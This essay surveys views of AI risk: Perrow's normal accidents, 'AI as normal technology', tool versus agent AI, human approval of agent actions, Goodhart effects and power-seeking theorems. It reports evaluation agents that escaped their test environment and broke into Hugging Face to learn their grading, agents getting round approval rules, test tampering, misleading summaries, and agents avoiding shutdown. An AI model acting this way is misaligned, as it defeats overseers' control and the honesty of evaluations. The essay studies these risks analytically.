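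Perrow thought two properties together make such accidents unavoidable. A system has **interactive complexity** if its parts can affect one another in ways that its designers didn't plan and its operators can't readily see. It has **tight coupling** if one step follows another quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack or chance to pause. Complexity produces failures that nobody foresaw, and tight coupling lets them spread before anybody understands them. A nuclear power station has both properties, whereas a university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem with one course rarely spreads quickly to the rest of the institution.

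Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the way the system is built, not because they happen often. He accepted that most accidents have simpler causes, but warned that extra safeguards can increase the danger, since each new alarm or backup is another part that can interact with the rest. A system with 10 components has 45 possible pairs, and one with 100 has 4,950. Failures can also involve three or four components at once.

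A tool with no goals can still carry intrinsic risk because of its complexity. The nuclear plant at Three Mile Island had no goals, but its complexity contributed to the accident there. An office could create similar conditions by connecting several AI agents to its email, accounts and customer records. One agent might misread a message, and a second later another might pay an invoice because of that mistake.

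Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's recommended measures address these properties. Least privilege reduces the number of possible interactions, and a circuit breaker loosens the coupling. They mention that regulators introduced new circuit breakers after the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden stock-market fall in which automated trading probably played a part. But Perrow would be less optimistic about adding monitors and automated judges, and his theory implies that a company with every incentive to be careful could still have an accident. He recommended giving up nuclear power and nuclear weapons, which he considered the worst cases.

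Other scholars dispute Perrow's pessimism. Researchers who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control found organisations that ran complex, tightly coupled operations with very few serious accidents, thanks to constant training and a habit of reporting small errors. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two views by studying near misses with American nuclear weapons, and thought the record fitted Perrow's theory better. The theory's main weakness is that complexity and coupling are hard to measure beforehand, which makes it easy to call an accident inevitable once it has happened.

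Safety engineers have tried to make this way of thinking more practical. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies to AI a method that models people and machines as a single control structure to find what could cause a loss of control. *Engineering a Safer World*, an essay that applies the engineer Nancy Leveson's ideas to AI, describes loss of control as more a process that unfolds over time than a single decisive moment. If that is right, there is usually time to notice it and act, if someone is watching and has the authority to stop the work.

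### Objections, and what the authors now say

Many critics accept the view's economic claims but reject its safety claims. *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) takes this position. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, in May 2026 that their argument about misuse never relied on slow adoption. Attackers don't need to retrain staff or redesign factories, so the danger depends on whether a new capability helps them more than it helps defenders. This is a fair reading of their original essay, but it also means that slow adoption, the best-supported part of their view, offers little protection against criminals.

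The fast adoption of coding agents is the clearest challenge to the idea that AI adoption takes decades. In an undated note, Narayanan says that many companies and teams have basically reached the point where AI writes all their code, which a year earlier was still a widespread hope or fear. He adds that they still need human engineers, that they release software only moderately faster, and that the benefit to users remains unclear. These observations are a good answer to predictions of sudden mass unemployment. They are less reassuring about safety, because a coding agent with its user's passwords can wipe a database on its first day, whether or not it has made the firm more productive.

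In February 2026, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote "AI as Normal Technology", proposed a new way of evaluating AI agents with their colleagues. They want developers to measure reliability separately from accuracy because reliability has lagged behind (Berkman Klein Center, 2026). Suppose one agent always completes the same 90 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other ten, while a second has a one-in-ten chance of failing any task. Both are 90% accurate. Users can learn not to give the first agent the ten tasks it fails. The second has only about a 35% chance of completing ten tasks in a row (0.9¹⁰), and users can't predict which tasks it will fail. This unreliability should discourage companies from using agents for important work, but only if they measure it.

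The most damaging objection to this view is that AI can cause harm before it is deployed. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that benefits and risks "are realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed". In 2026, hundreds of agents that OpenAI was still evaluating got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the evaluation was grading them. This happened before any customer had adopted the agents, so hospitals and regulators had no chance to be cautious.

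The events also contradict the claim that bad behaviour leads to an immediate shutdown. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI saw models escaping their isolated test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue. Commercial pressure seems to have worked against safety. Marcus (2026) reproduces, in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring of the tests. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as fast as possible to release the models on time.

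Legal pressure came afterwards. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) list inquiries by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general, and worry that talk of "rogue" agents will help the company's defence by drawing attention away from its managers' decisions.

In September 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan conceded that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They still maintain that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, and that extra money would do more good if spent on control than on alignment. They want the law to make companies clearly liable for what their agents do. But they no longer say that existing security methods can solve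 the problem, and they say that keeping control of more capable agents will take new research and changes in how companies run themselves.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by a group of forecasters at the AI Futures Project, rejects six claims in Kapoor and Narayanan's essay, including that AI progress has strict speed limits and that control is sufficient without alignment. Cyberattack capabilities, at least, did grow faster than Kapoor and Narayanan expected. The two attribute their misjudgment to having underplayed "jaggedness", AI's tendency to be far better at some things than at others. Jaggedness matters a good deal for their view because a system that is mediocre at most jobs can still be dangerous if it excels at breaking into computers.

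They do not dispute that agents have improved. In May 2026 they and their colleagues examined Google's announcement that a team of agents had built an operating system for $916.92. They criticised Google for releasing neither the code nor the instructions, which ran to thousands of lines, but agreed there was growing evidence that agents can work for very long periods on certain tasks without getting stuck.

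### Which predictions have held

The prediction that AI's economic effects would be gradual has held up best. Kapoor and Narayanan recount that even Thompson agreed that growth was average, American unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to automation. *ai is not normal technology* likewise says they are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but argues that this is the wrong question and that it matters more whether AI will change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did.

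Kapoor and Narayanan also claim success for their "continuity hypothesis". The agents' misbehaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done, and the public reacted fiercely. This is some evidence that warnings come before disasters. But only the agents that were caught could be counted, so the incidents cannot show that every agent is bad at hiding its misbehaviour. Warnings also help only if the people who receive them act, and OpenAI's managers did not act on theirs in May.

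Narayanan and Kapoor expected companies to take basic precautions and danger to begin with deployment. Both expectations have failed, as they largely admit. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay also predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *ai is not normal technology* disputes both predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor had already admitted that the wording needed care, since it was unclear how much allowance to make for minor human failings such as impatience. This will make it hard to agree on when either prediction has failed.

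The largest open question is whether AI will start to improve itself by building better AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes a rival view on which AI will soon automate most AI research, superintelligence will quickly follow, and the world will change radically soon after. He notes that each claim combines a direction with a speed and a scale, so one can accept the direction but doubt the speed and scale. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, told a machine-learning conference in July that his framework is correct unless and until something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern.

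That condition means the framework has no answer for the case its critics fear most, but it also identifies what would overturn the framework. In his note, Narayanan argues that people keep control because they remain a bottleneck, doing the parts of the work that nobody can specify well enough to hand over. He thinks that control could break down in a fully closed loop, which has no such points for human oversight, and that regulating such loops would be better than limiting computing power.

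## AI as an agent

Narayanan expects people to keep control for as long as AI can't finish the work without them. AI agents weaken that protection because they are designed to carry out many steps without a person approving each one. People who call AI an agent argue that software that acts can do harm in ways that software that only answers cannot, and that companies have strong reasons to build software that acts. They need not think AI is malicious or even aware.

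### What makes something an agent

Margaryan's test for an agent requires forethought, intention and self-reflection, but the philosopher Daniel Dennett required much less. He gave the example of predicting a chess computer's moves. Tracing the current through its circuits is hopeless in practice, and working through its program line by line is very slow. It is quicker to assume that the computer wants to win and knows the rules, and then look for its best move. Dennett called this the intentional stance. In this functional sense, a system is an agent if ascribing goals to it is the best way to predict its behaviour, regardless of what happens inside it.

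On this test, agency comes in degrees. You can predict a thermostat without attributing goals to it, since one rule about temperature covers everything it does. A robot vacuum cleaner that finds its way round a chair is a borderline case. Most of what you can predict about a coding agent comes from knowing its goals. If you block its first way of installing a program, you can be fairly sure it will try another, though you can't say which command it will use.

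Engineers have for decades used "agent" in roughly the sense that Western University's *We the Doomers*, by an engineer who works on AI, describes: something that observes, draws inferences, plans and acts towards a goal that somebody else has set. At IBM the author worked with agents that decided which warehouse aisle a bulk order should come from. Economists instead use the word for a party with its own interests, such as an employee, and ask how a "principal", such as the employer, can get the agent to do what the principal wants. The author thinks engineers concentrated on how agents reach goals and rarely asked who sets those goals.

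*Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a University of Michigan working paper, uses "agency" for a kind of process and "agent" for a system whose internal architecture enables it to carry out that process. The distinction is useful for AI because the same model may be part of an agent in one product and only answer questions in another.

The argument that agents are risky depends only on the functional sense of "agent". Suppose a company tells an agent to cut its cloud-computing bill. The agent looks for actions that lower the bill, tries another when one fails, and doesn't ask before each step. If one of those actions is to delete backups that nobody mentioned, the company loses them whether or not the agent has intentions in Margaryan's sense. Her definition matters more for blame, and she has good reason not to let a company pass responsibility to software that can't reflect on what it did.

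Margaryan quotes Harari's full claim that AI "is not a tool, it is an agent" and is the first technology able to make decisions and invent new ideas by itself. He is largely right in the functional sense, since agents make decisions that no person has made, and the Go program AlphaGo tried positions that never came up in the human games it learned from. "First" is too strong, because trading programs were placing orders on their own years before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. The contrast with tools is also misleading, because most models can be used as tools or as agents.

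### The map service that proposes routes

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who co-ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, declined to recommend the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked on the dangers of advanced AI. One of his reasons, given in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), was that he thought the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent.

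Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. It scores many possible routes for distance and traffic, then displays the best. If you don't like the route, you can change the settings or ignore it. He illustrated the difference between a tool and an agent with two short programs. Both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The tool then explains the action and its likely consequences to the user, whereas the agent carries it out. Programmers can choose the tool wherever they can separate the calculation from what follows it. Karnofsky believed they could do this in nearly all existing software, and that a tool "ought to be our default picture" of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle the full range of intellectual work.

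In reply to objections, he argued that a tool that needed more data could report what to collect and why. Anyone who built an agent anyway to get ahead of rivals would already be ignoring ordinary caution and would probably ignore a theory of safe AI too. He therefore proposed security measures to stop people launching such agents.

Yudkowsky answered that the simple instruction "just make suggestions" is hard to turn into a program. Google Maps can evaluate any route exactly, but no program can go through every possible plan for curing a disease. It has to search selectively, so its answer depends on how it searches as well as on what the user wanted. Explaining the answer is harder still. A full explanation of why a chess computer recommends a pawn move would be a tree of billions of positions. If an AI proposes a DNA sequence for a cancer drug, people may be unable to check that the resulting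 protein will fold as predicted.

Requiring users to understand the plan creates a new problem. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a reader, a patient asks an AI for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI does nothing except tell the patient, with 99.999% confidence, that death is certain and near. The patient then commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

He also disputed the claim that most software advises people. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mixture without anyone's approval. People notice the programs that require their input and forget the far larger number that run without it. This was the better of his arguments as a forecast because it didn't rely on assumptions about superhuman AI.

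In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that he had come to take the risks of advanced AI much more seriously. Open Philanthropy's longer *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* gives some of his reasons. He had learned more about reinforcement learning, which seemed to make an effective agent easier to build than an effective tool, and about deep learning, which made it very hard to see how a program reached its answer. He had also noticed that AI researchers who were sceptical of the risks were not using his argument. He still thought tools had some potential.

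### Why tools become agents

The essayist Gwern Branwen made the most thorough case against relying on tool AIs in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The pressure to turn tools into agents comes from the people who build and buy AI, so the "want" in the title is a joke. The essay makes one argument about money and another about learning, and they are not equally convincing.

The economic argument for AI agents is that people want results more than advice. Requiring a person to approve each action also limits speed. According to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts take up more of the total time. Suppose an AI needs two seconds to choose an action and a person needs 30 to approve it. An infinitely fast AI would cut the total from 32 seconds to 30. Removing the person would cut it to two, making the process sixteen times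 faster, and this gain grows as the AI gets faster.

One of Branwen's examples is "advanced chess", where people play with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose the moves and used the machine to check for blunders, but from about 2007 players increasingly lost because of human errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. The US Air Force struggled to find enough pilots to oversee its drones, and Branwen saw signs that the pilots it had were becoming rubber stamps. Trading firms also could not keep many people involved in their automated trading, so they were slow to react when something went wrong. In 2012 a faulty program at one firm, Knight Capital, lost about $440 million in 45 minutes. Branwen accepts that regulation and the fear of disasters may slow the move towards more autonomous systems, but expects the pressure for it to remain.

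The learning argument is that a system that can act will also become better at answering questions. For example, a program learning the point on a scale above which a part fails needs on the order of a thousand randomly chosen examples to locate that point to within a thousandth of the scale. If it can choose which part to test next, it can halve the remaining range each time and needs about ten. AlphaGo started by predicting the moves in records of human games and became superhuman only after playing against itself. A robot arm would hardly ever grip an object successfully if it learned from random movements, but it soon would if it tried its best movement and then improved on it.

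Branwen adds that an agent can always imitate a tool by doing nothing except answer, so the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. That is true, but the argument uses "action" broadly, to include choosing which part of a picture to examine or which examples to train on. A program can do both without being able to act in the outside world, for example by sending an email. Once AlphaGo had learned from playing, its owners could still have used it only to suggest moves. The learning argument is therefore a reason for developers to train models by trial and error, but the case for a hospital letting the finished model prescribe rests almost entirely on the economic argument.

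### Who was right

Karnofsky looked right for a while, because the first widely used chatbots wrote text and left people to act on it. *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, an April 2023 online discussion, gave him credit for partly foreseeing them, but noted that developers were already turning them into agents as fast as they could. One participant observed that chatbots interpret requests with a good deal of common sense, unlike the disastrously literal machines in older warnings about AI.

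In an IBM survey cited by *Agency in Humans and AI*, 99% of 1,000 people developing AI for businesses were exploring or building agents. But "exploring" can mean very little, so measurements of what agents can do are more informative.

The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) proposed judging models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long a skilled person takes. Testers time people on software tasks, run the model several times on each task, and fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

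In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, which is less than a fourfold increase per year. On METR's earlier set of tasks, it had doubled faster from 2023 onwards, every 165 days. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were still improving fast and had become harder to measure.

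Even specialists found the pace hard to predict. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, guessed that the record would rise from about five hours to 24 by the end of the year. In March, after a new model reached about 12 hours, she called that guess much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). She didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, because METR had few tasks long enough to tell the best models apart, and the estimate's 95% confidence interval ran from about 5 to 66 hours.

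METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a 12-hour horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent works alone, and that agents usually finish several times faster than people. Difficulty is based on the time a skilled newcomer to the project would need, which is longer than for someone who already knows it. Success half the time is also a low standard for real work. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR put the best public models in early 2026 at about 12 hours for 50% success but 1.5 hours for 80%. On tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes as illegitimate.

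The trend is more certain than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

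*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) raises a more serious challenge about ordinary work, using figures that OpenAI and Google published on AI use inside their own companies. Estimates of the 80%-success horizon extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam mainly criticizes other people's extrapolations, and METR itself found that agents do worse on messier tasks. The gap is a good reason to doubt forecasts that agents will soon replace whole professions. It is less reassuring about safety, because an agent that fails at its task has still taken actions.

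Models are also weaker on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Karnofsky had hoped that a tool would be good enough at thinking about AI safety to make earlier work on the subject unnecessary, but in late 2026 open-ended advice of that kind was one of the things models did worst.

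Overall, Branwen's economic forecast has been the most accurate. Karnofsky was right that developers can run almost any model as a tool, but wrong to expect that they mostly would. His two short programs also fit long tasks badly, because they require the AI to finish its calculation before anyone acts. METR describes a typical task of several hours as fixing a complex system in which each repair exposes previously hidden problems. The agent has to run something to find out what to do next, so a person who wants to keep it in tool mode must approve every step.

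### Approving 10,000 actions a day

Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day and a person needs 30 seconds to review each one. Reviewing them all would take about 83 hours a day. The company would need more than ten people reviewing for eight hours each without a break, and every agent would spend most of its time waiting. Few companies would pay for this, so they look for a cheaper alternative.

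Checking a random 5% sample of actions takes reviewers a little over four hours a day. Sampling works well for catching recurring faults. If 100 of the 10,000 actions share the same fault, the chance that the sample misses all of them is only about 0.6%. But a single disastrous action has a 95% chance of going unreviewed. Sampling also usually happens after the payment has been sent or the file deleted.

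**Reviewing only risky actions.** The company can let an agent read files freely but require approval for deletions, payments and messages to outsiders. If 2% of actions qualify, reviewers could spend three minutes on each and finish in ten hours. They would probably make better decisions than someone who rushes through everything. However, the company then depends on whatever sorts the actions, and individually harmless steps can add up to a harmful result. For example, an agent could copy customer records into a folder, then make the folder public an hour later. Agents may also find a way around the approval rule, as some did in 2026.

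**Approving by habit.** At three seconds per action, one person can approve all 10,000 in just over eight hours. It is easy to slip into approving this way when nearly every request is harmless. A similar habit is well documented among doctors. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that they overrode between 49% and 96% of the drug-safety warnings on their computers. The habit forms because many of those warnings deserve to be overridden. Approving by habit removes the protection, but after an accident the records still show that a person agreed to the action.

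For most companies, a mixture of the first two is probably best, with careful review of the riskiest actions and a random sample of the rest. Most actions would still happen without a human decision, so the limits on what an agent can access matter more than the approvals.

### Keeping AI a tool by design

The approval problem arises because the AI can act in the first place. Several researchers would rather not build general-purpose agents at all.

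The engineer Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that very capable AI could take the form of many separate services, each with a limited task. For a bridge design, one service might generate plans, another might check them for structural faults and a third might estimate costs, while engineers choose among the results. No service needs a lasting goal or a view of the whole project. Drexler thought that even AI research could work like this, with people deciding which improvements to adopt. Branwen lists the report as the opposing forecast, in which narrow tools win in the market despite the advantages of agency. However, someone has to connect the services, and if a company gives that job to an AI because it is cheaper than a manager, the services together become an agent.

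In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would have no goals to pursue in the world. One part would develop theories to explain the data, and another would answer questions by weighing those theories. It would give its answers as probabilities, to show how uncertain they are. One intended use is as a guardrail for ordinary AI agents. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action will cause harm, and the system would block the action if the estimate were above a set limit. It could check every action even if an agent took 10,000, which would be too many for a person to check.

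Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea. In 2024, he and colleagues had worked out mathematical limits on the probability of harm when several theories of the world remain plausible. The method relies on the most pessimistic theory that is still credible. They tested it on a simulated slot machine that could explode, and described turning it into a practical guardrail as an open problem. An office agent has many more possible actions than the slot machine, and the disasters it could cause are less obvious.

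Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, would limit autonomy more directly. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argued that AI is most dangerous when one system combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. His plan would still allow AI with only one or two of these. A self-driving car, for example, acts by itself but can do little besides drive. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, outperforms people at that one task but takes no actions. Its database covers more than 200 million proteins, and biologists decide what to do with the predictions, so AI can be very valuable without autonomy. But autonomy is the easiest of the three properties to add later. A programmer can put a capable chatbot in a loop that carries out its commands, so Aguirre also wants legal limits on the computing power behind the most capable models.

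All these proposals assume that advice is much safer than action. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, disputed this in *Tools versus agents*, a reply to Karnofsky. Armstrong argued that a realistic plan from a very capable AI would be a long list of instructions to fund this laboratory and run that code, with no label such as "cure all diseases" or "kill everyone". People would have to rely on the AI's summary to know what the plan would do. If the AI rates summaries by whether people will approve of them, a misleading summary may get the best rating. Armstrong thought that writing good summaries was nearly the whole problem, and that spot checks would be weak protection.

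Armstrong took this further in *Tools want to become agents* (2014). He argued that a plan should make good use of the available resources, including the AI itself. For many goals, then, the best plan a tool can find is to turn the tool into an agent, or to have people consult it so often that it is effectively one. Readers objected that someone who asks Google Maps for the way to Tunbridge Wells doesn't get directions to Timbuktu. Another reader, replying to Armstrong's earlier essay, pointed out that a tool reports which plan would score highest if people carried it out, and has no stake in whether they do.

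That reply works for Google Maps, which scores routes without regard to how drivers will feel about the display, but not for an adviser trained on users' approval, because such training rewards whatever wording wins people over. Even honest advice has effects when enough people follow it. Branwen notes that drivers often blame map services for making traffic worse, since thousands of cars that each take the fastest route can jam the same side street. Taking away an AI's ability to act is a large gain because it stops the AI from deleting backups and making unauthorised payments, but how far its advice can be trusted still depends on what its training rewarded.

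## AI as an optimiser

An optimiser is a process that searches for whatever scores highest on some measure. Training is one example, since it repeatedly adjusts a model to raise its score, and the ranking software behind a social media feed is another. People who see AI this way argue that a powerful search with a slightly wrong measure can cause harm, even if everyone means well and the system acts only after a person approves the result.

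### Picking the highest score

Suppose a company tests 100 product designs and picks the one with the highest score. Each score is the design's true value plus an error unrelated to that value. The true values and the errors both follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

The winning design scores about 3.5 on average but is worth only about 1.8. Value and error vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of a high score. The bias comes from picking the winner, because a design with an error in its favour is more likely to win. The error on a randomly chosen design averages zero. With 10,000 designs, the winner scores about 5.4 and is worth about 2.7, so the wider search finds a better product, but the score overstates its value by more.

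If all errors were like this, stronger optimisation would do no harm. But suppose one design in a thousand triggers a fault in the test that adds between 100 and 1,000 points, whatever the design is worth. Among 100 designs, there is about a 10% chance that at least one triggers it, so the winner is still worth about 1.6 on average. Among 10,000 designs, about ten trigger it, and the one with the largest bonus almost always wins. That design is worth about 0 on average, no more than one picked at random.

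| | 100 designs | 10,000 designs |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's score, ordinary errors | 3.5 | 5.4 |
| Winner's true value, ordinary errors | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| Winner's true value, with the rare fault | 1.6 | about 0 |

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved general versions of both results. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. The outcome depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. If it is, and true value has a sufficiently thinner tail, raising the score required for acceptance eventually yields options of only average value. If the error's tail is thin enough and the error is independent of true value, raising the required score keeps increasing the value of the accepted options for as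 long as better options exist.

They also examined a common precaution. Developers who train a chatbot on people's ratings often build a reward model, a second network that predicts the ratings, and penalise the chatbot for straying too far from its original behaviour. This penalty may not help if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. For example, a chatbot could behave as before except in one reply per million, when it produces text that the reward model wrongly scores at ten million. Its average reward would rise by ten with almost no change in its behaviour, and its users would be no better off.

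Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. They used one to score 16,000 texts written by a chatbot, and the scores roughly followed a bell curve. A search for high-scoring strings found none that would have let the chatbot raise its reward easily. These results are reassuring about those two models, which were small even by 2024 standards. But the researchers doubted that error and value are independent, and warned that future sources of reward might be heavy-tailed.

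A score with an upper limit rules out enormous errors, but a model can still get full marks on a programming exercise by tampering with the tests. That is why the agents that broke into Hugging Face could gain from learning how the evaluation graded them.

### What happens to values the measure leaves out

In the product test, the error was unrelated to the design's value. The outlook is worse when the measure omits something people care about and the search can use it up. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modelled a person who cares about several features of the world and a robot whose score covers only some of them. Resources are limited, so more of one feature eventually means less of another.

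They proved that if the robot's optimisation settles at a final state, every feature omitted from its objective ends up at its lowest possible level. If any of an omitted feature were left, the robot could trade a little of it for more of a feature the objective includes, so it would not yet have finished optimising.

That outcome may still be tolerable if the minimum is not too bad. Their main theorem gives conditions under which there is no limit to how badly off the person ends up. Roughly, the conditions are that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, and that at least one feature the measure omits can fall very low. A better search algorithm does not help, because the measure itself is flawed.

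Their example is a feed whose designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Each is given a number, and the total value is the sum of the four. The squares of the numbers can't add up to more than 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the score, because the other two are hard to measure.

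Suppose revenue and engagement both start at 2, and diversity and well-being at about 6.8, for a total of 17.6. As the software raises the first two equally, the total improves until all four reach 5, which makes 20. Judged by these early results, the feed would look like a success. But the software's score is still rising, so it continues until revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 and the other two are at zero, for a total of 14.1.

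Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also studied two remedies. In the first, the robot leaves every omitted feature unchanged, so any gain in its score is a real gain, but designers would need a way to protect features they never thought to list. In the second, people keep revising the measure, which works in their model if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. If it might destroy a lot of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, the safest choice is to switch it off immediately.

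The theorem assumes that one fixed measure guides the optimisation forever, but real companies change their measures. Whether they do so in time depends on whether anyone is watching the features that the measure leaves out.

### Engagement-driven feeds

Feeds are the most familiar case because they run something like the product test every time someone opens an app. The software predicts how likely the user is to click, watch or reply, then puts the posts with the highest predictions at the top. A post that provokes people into replying can rank above one they would be glad to have read. People who make posts add a second search by noticing what spreads and producing more of it, so the engagement measure affects what people write as well as what they see.

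Brookings' commentary *The HAL dilemma* (2025) cites YouTube as a system that caused harm by doing exactly what its owners asked. It says YouTube maximised engagement by promoting controversy and misinformation, but offers no evidence for this. An audit of Twitter by Smitha Milli and colleagues is more useful. They compared the posts chosen by Twitter's engagement ranking with the newest posts from the accounts each user followed. The ranking favoured angry posts that attacked the other political side, and users did not prefer the political posts it picked for them.

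That is good evidence that clicks are a poor proxy for what users say they want, but it doesn't show how much feeds have harmed society. The more alarming version of the optimiser view is about systems that would make plans and resist their owners' attempts to change them, which a ranking system doesn't do.

### The paperclip maximiser and instrumental convergence

In a 2003 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a very capable AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It acquires steel and energy so that it can make more paperclips. It avoids being switched off and stops people from changing its goal, because either would lead to fewer paperclips. Eventually, without disliking anybody, it turns everything within reach into paperclips or paperclip factories.

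The same steps would help with many goals besides making paperclips. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and improve their own abilities unless their designers took care to prevent it. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom developed this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with many different goals have reason to pursue the same means.

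A modest goal doesn't obviously avoid the problem. An AI told to make exactly 100 paperclips could still use more resources to recount them, because it can never be completely certain that it has made 100. This applies only to a strict maximiser, which values every tiny increase in the probability that it has met its goal. A system that stops when the result is good enough would count once and finish.

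Designers can also create the problem by rewarding a useful means for its own sake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows mathematically how a small reward of this kind can outweigh the reward for the intended goal. For example, an agent might get 1,000 points for finishing a project and then spend 100,000 steps on routine work that earns nothing, an average of about 0.01 points per step. If its designers also give it 0.05 points for each step it holds a large budget, it scores higher by keeping the budget and never finishing the project.

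### The power-seeking theorem

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to replace such stories with a proof. In a toy version of the argument, an agent can end up in room A, in room B or shut down. We know nothing about its goal and assume no survival instinct, so we draw a reward for each of the three end states independently from the same distribution. Each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so two thirds of the possible goals favour avoiding shutdown. With 100 end states, only one of which is shutdown, 99% do.

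The theorem itself doesn't require independent draws. Any three different rewards, such as 5, 3 and 1, can be assigned to the three end states in six ways, and in four of them the highest reward goes to one of the rooms. Turner and colleagues extended this counting to environments in which an agent moves through many states. In their terms, avoiding shutdown is optimal for "most" reward functions if it is optimal for at least half of the ways to reassign any given set of rewards.

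They defined power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To measure it, they took the best reward the agent could go on to get under each possible goal, and averaged these over all the goals. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent with one end state left has a power of 1/2. With two to choose from it has 2/3, and with three it has 3/4.

More power is not always better, even in this theory. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives a case in which moving to a position with power 3/4 is optimal for only a third of goals. Moving to a position with power 2/3 is optimal for the rest, because the more powerful position is a detour, as a well-connected hub airport is for travellers who could fly direct.

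The result about shutdown rests on several assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in.
- The agent behaves optimally for its reward, which real systems hardly ever do.
- It cares about its average reward over an unlimited future, so a delay costs it nothing.
- Shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave.
- Every way of assigning the rewards to the states counts equally.

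The last assumption matters most, because developers don't assign rewards at random. The paper acknowledges this, but notes that it may be hard to specify a reward that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking. It also conjectures, going beyond the theorem, that optimal agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

### How much convergence can predict

Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that a means can be useful for an agent's goals without the agent pursuing it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. And an agent that does pursue power need not pursue enough of it to disempower humanity, just as most people want to be paid but very few want to rule the world. So arguments for catastrophic risk from AI need a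 much stronger claim than the one Bostrom and Omohundro defended.

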